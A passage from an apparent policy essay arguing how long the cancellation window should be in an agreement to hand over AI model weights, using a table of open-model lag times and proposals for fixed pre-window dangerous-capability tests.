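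There is less evidence for a longer window. OpenAI needed 25 days for its last postponement, and may have spent some of that time on other preparations. The US government considered 90 days but settled on 30. None of these figures measures how long it takes to find an unknown danger, and no one seems to have published such a measurement.

The lag of open models gives a rough upper limit. Suppose the supplier launches a model as a hosted service and queues the weights on the same day, and a comparable open model appears four to seven months later. The table shows how long the recipient would have the weights before the open model appears, counting a month as 30 days.

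| Window | If open models trail by 4 months | If open models trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 3.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 30 days | 3 months | 6 months |
| 90 days | 1 month | 4 months |
| 150 days | None, because the open model comes a month earlier | 2 months |

The same figures suggest that if the authority cancelled on the last day, day 90, an open model with similar hacking skills would follow roughly one to four months later. That delay could still give people valuable time to repair their software. After 150 days, the longest wait that two postponements would allow, both the promise and the right to cancel it might be worth very little.

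These limits are based only on hacking tests. Open models may trail by a different amount in biology, where a mistake could kill far more people. The lag could also grow if China restricted open releases. A longer window would then burden the recipient less, and a cancellation would protect people for longer.

Thinking Machines proposes having no fixed date, which is the safest choice when testers do not know what they are looking for. But this gives the recipient no promise to rely on, and a supplier that wanted to back out could always ask for more evidence. It would be better to fix both the tests and the time. The agreement would list what the lab must complete before the 90 days start, including tests on retrained versions, tests with many copies working together, and a minimum number of attempts at each dangerous task. The 90 days would then be for following up what those tests found.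 If the supplier delayed the tests by withholding access, it would owe the same compensation as for a cancellation.

About three months therefore seems a reasonable window for a model whose dangerous abilities are close to those of models already in circulation. It is much harder to defend for a model that goes well beyond them, because nobody knows what the tests have missed and no substitute exists to limit the damage. For such models, the supplier could promise the weights only after its next model had entered service. The recipient would be one generation behind, but the cancel authority could draw on months of real use before the countdown started.
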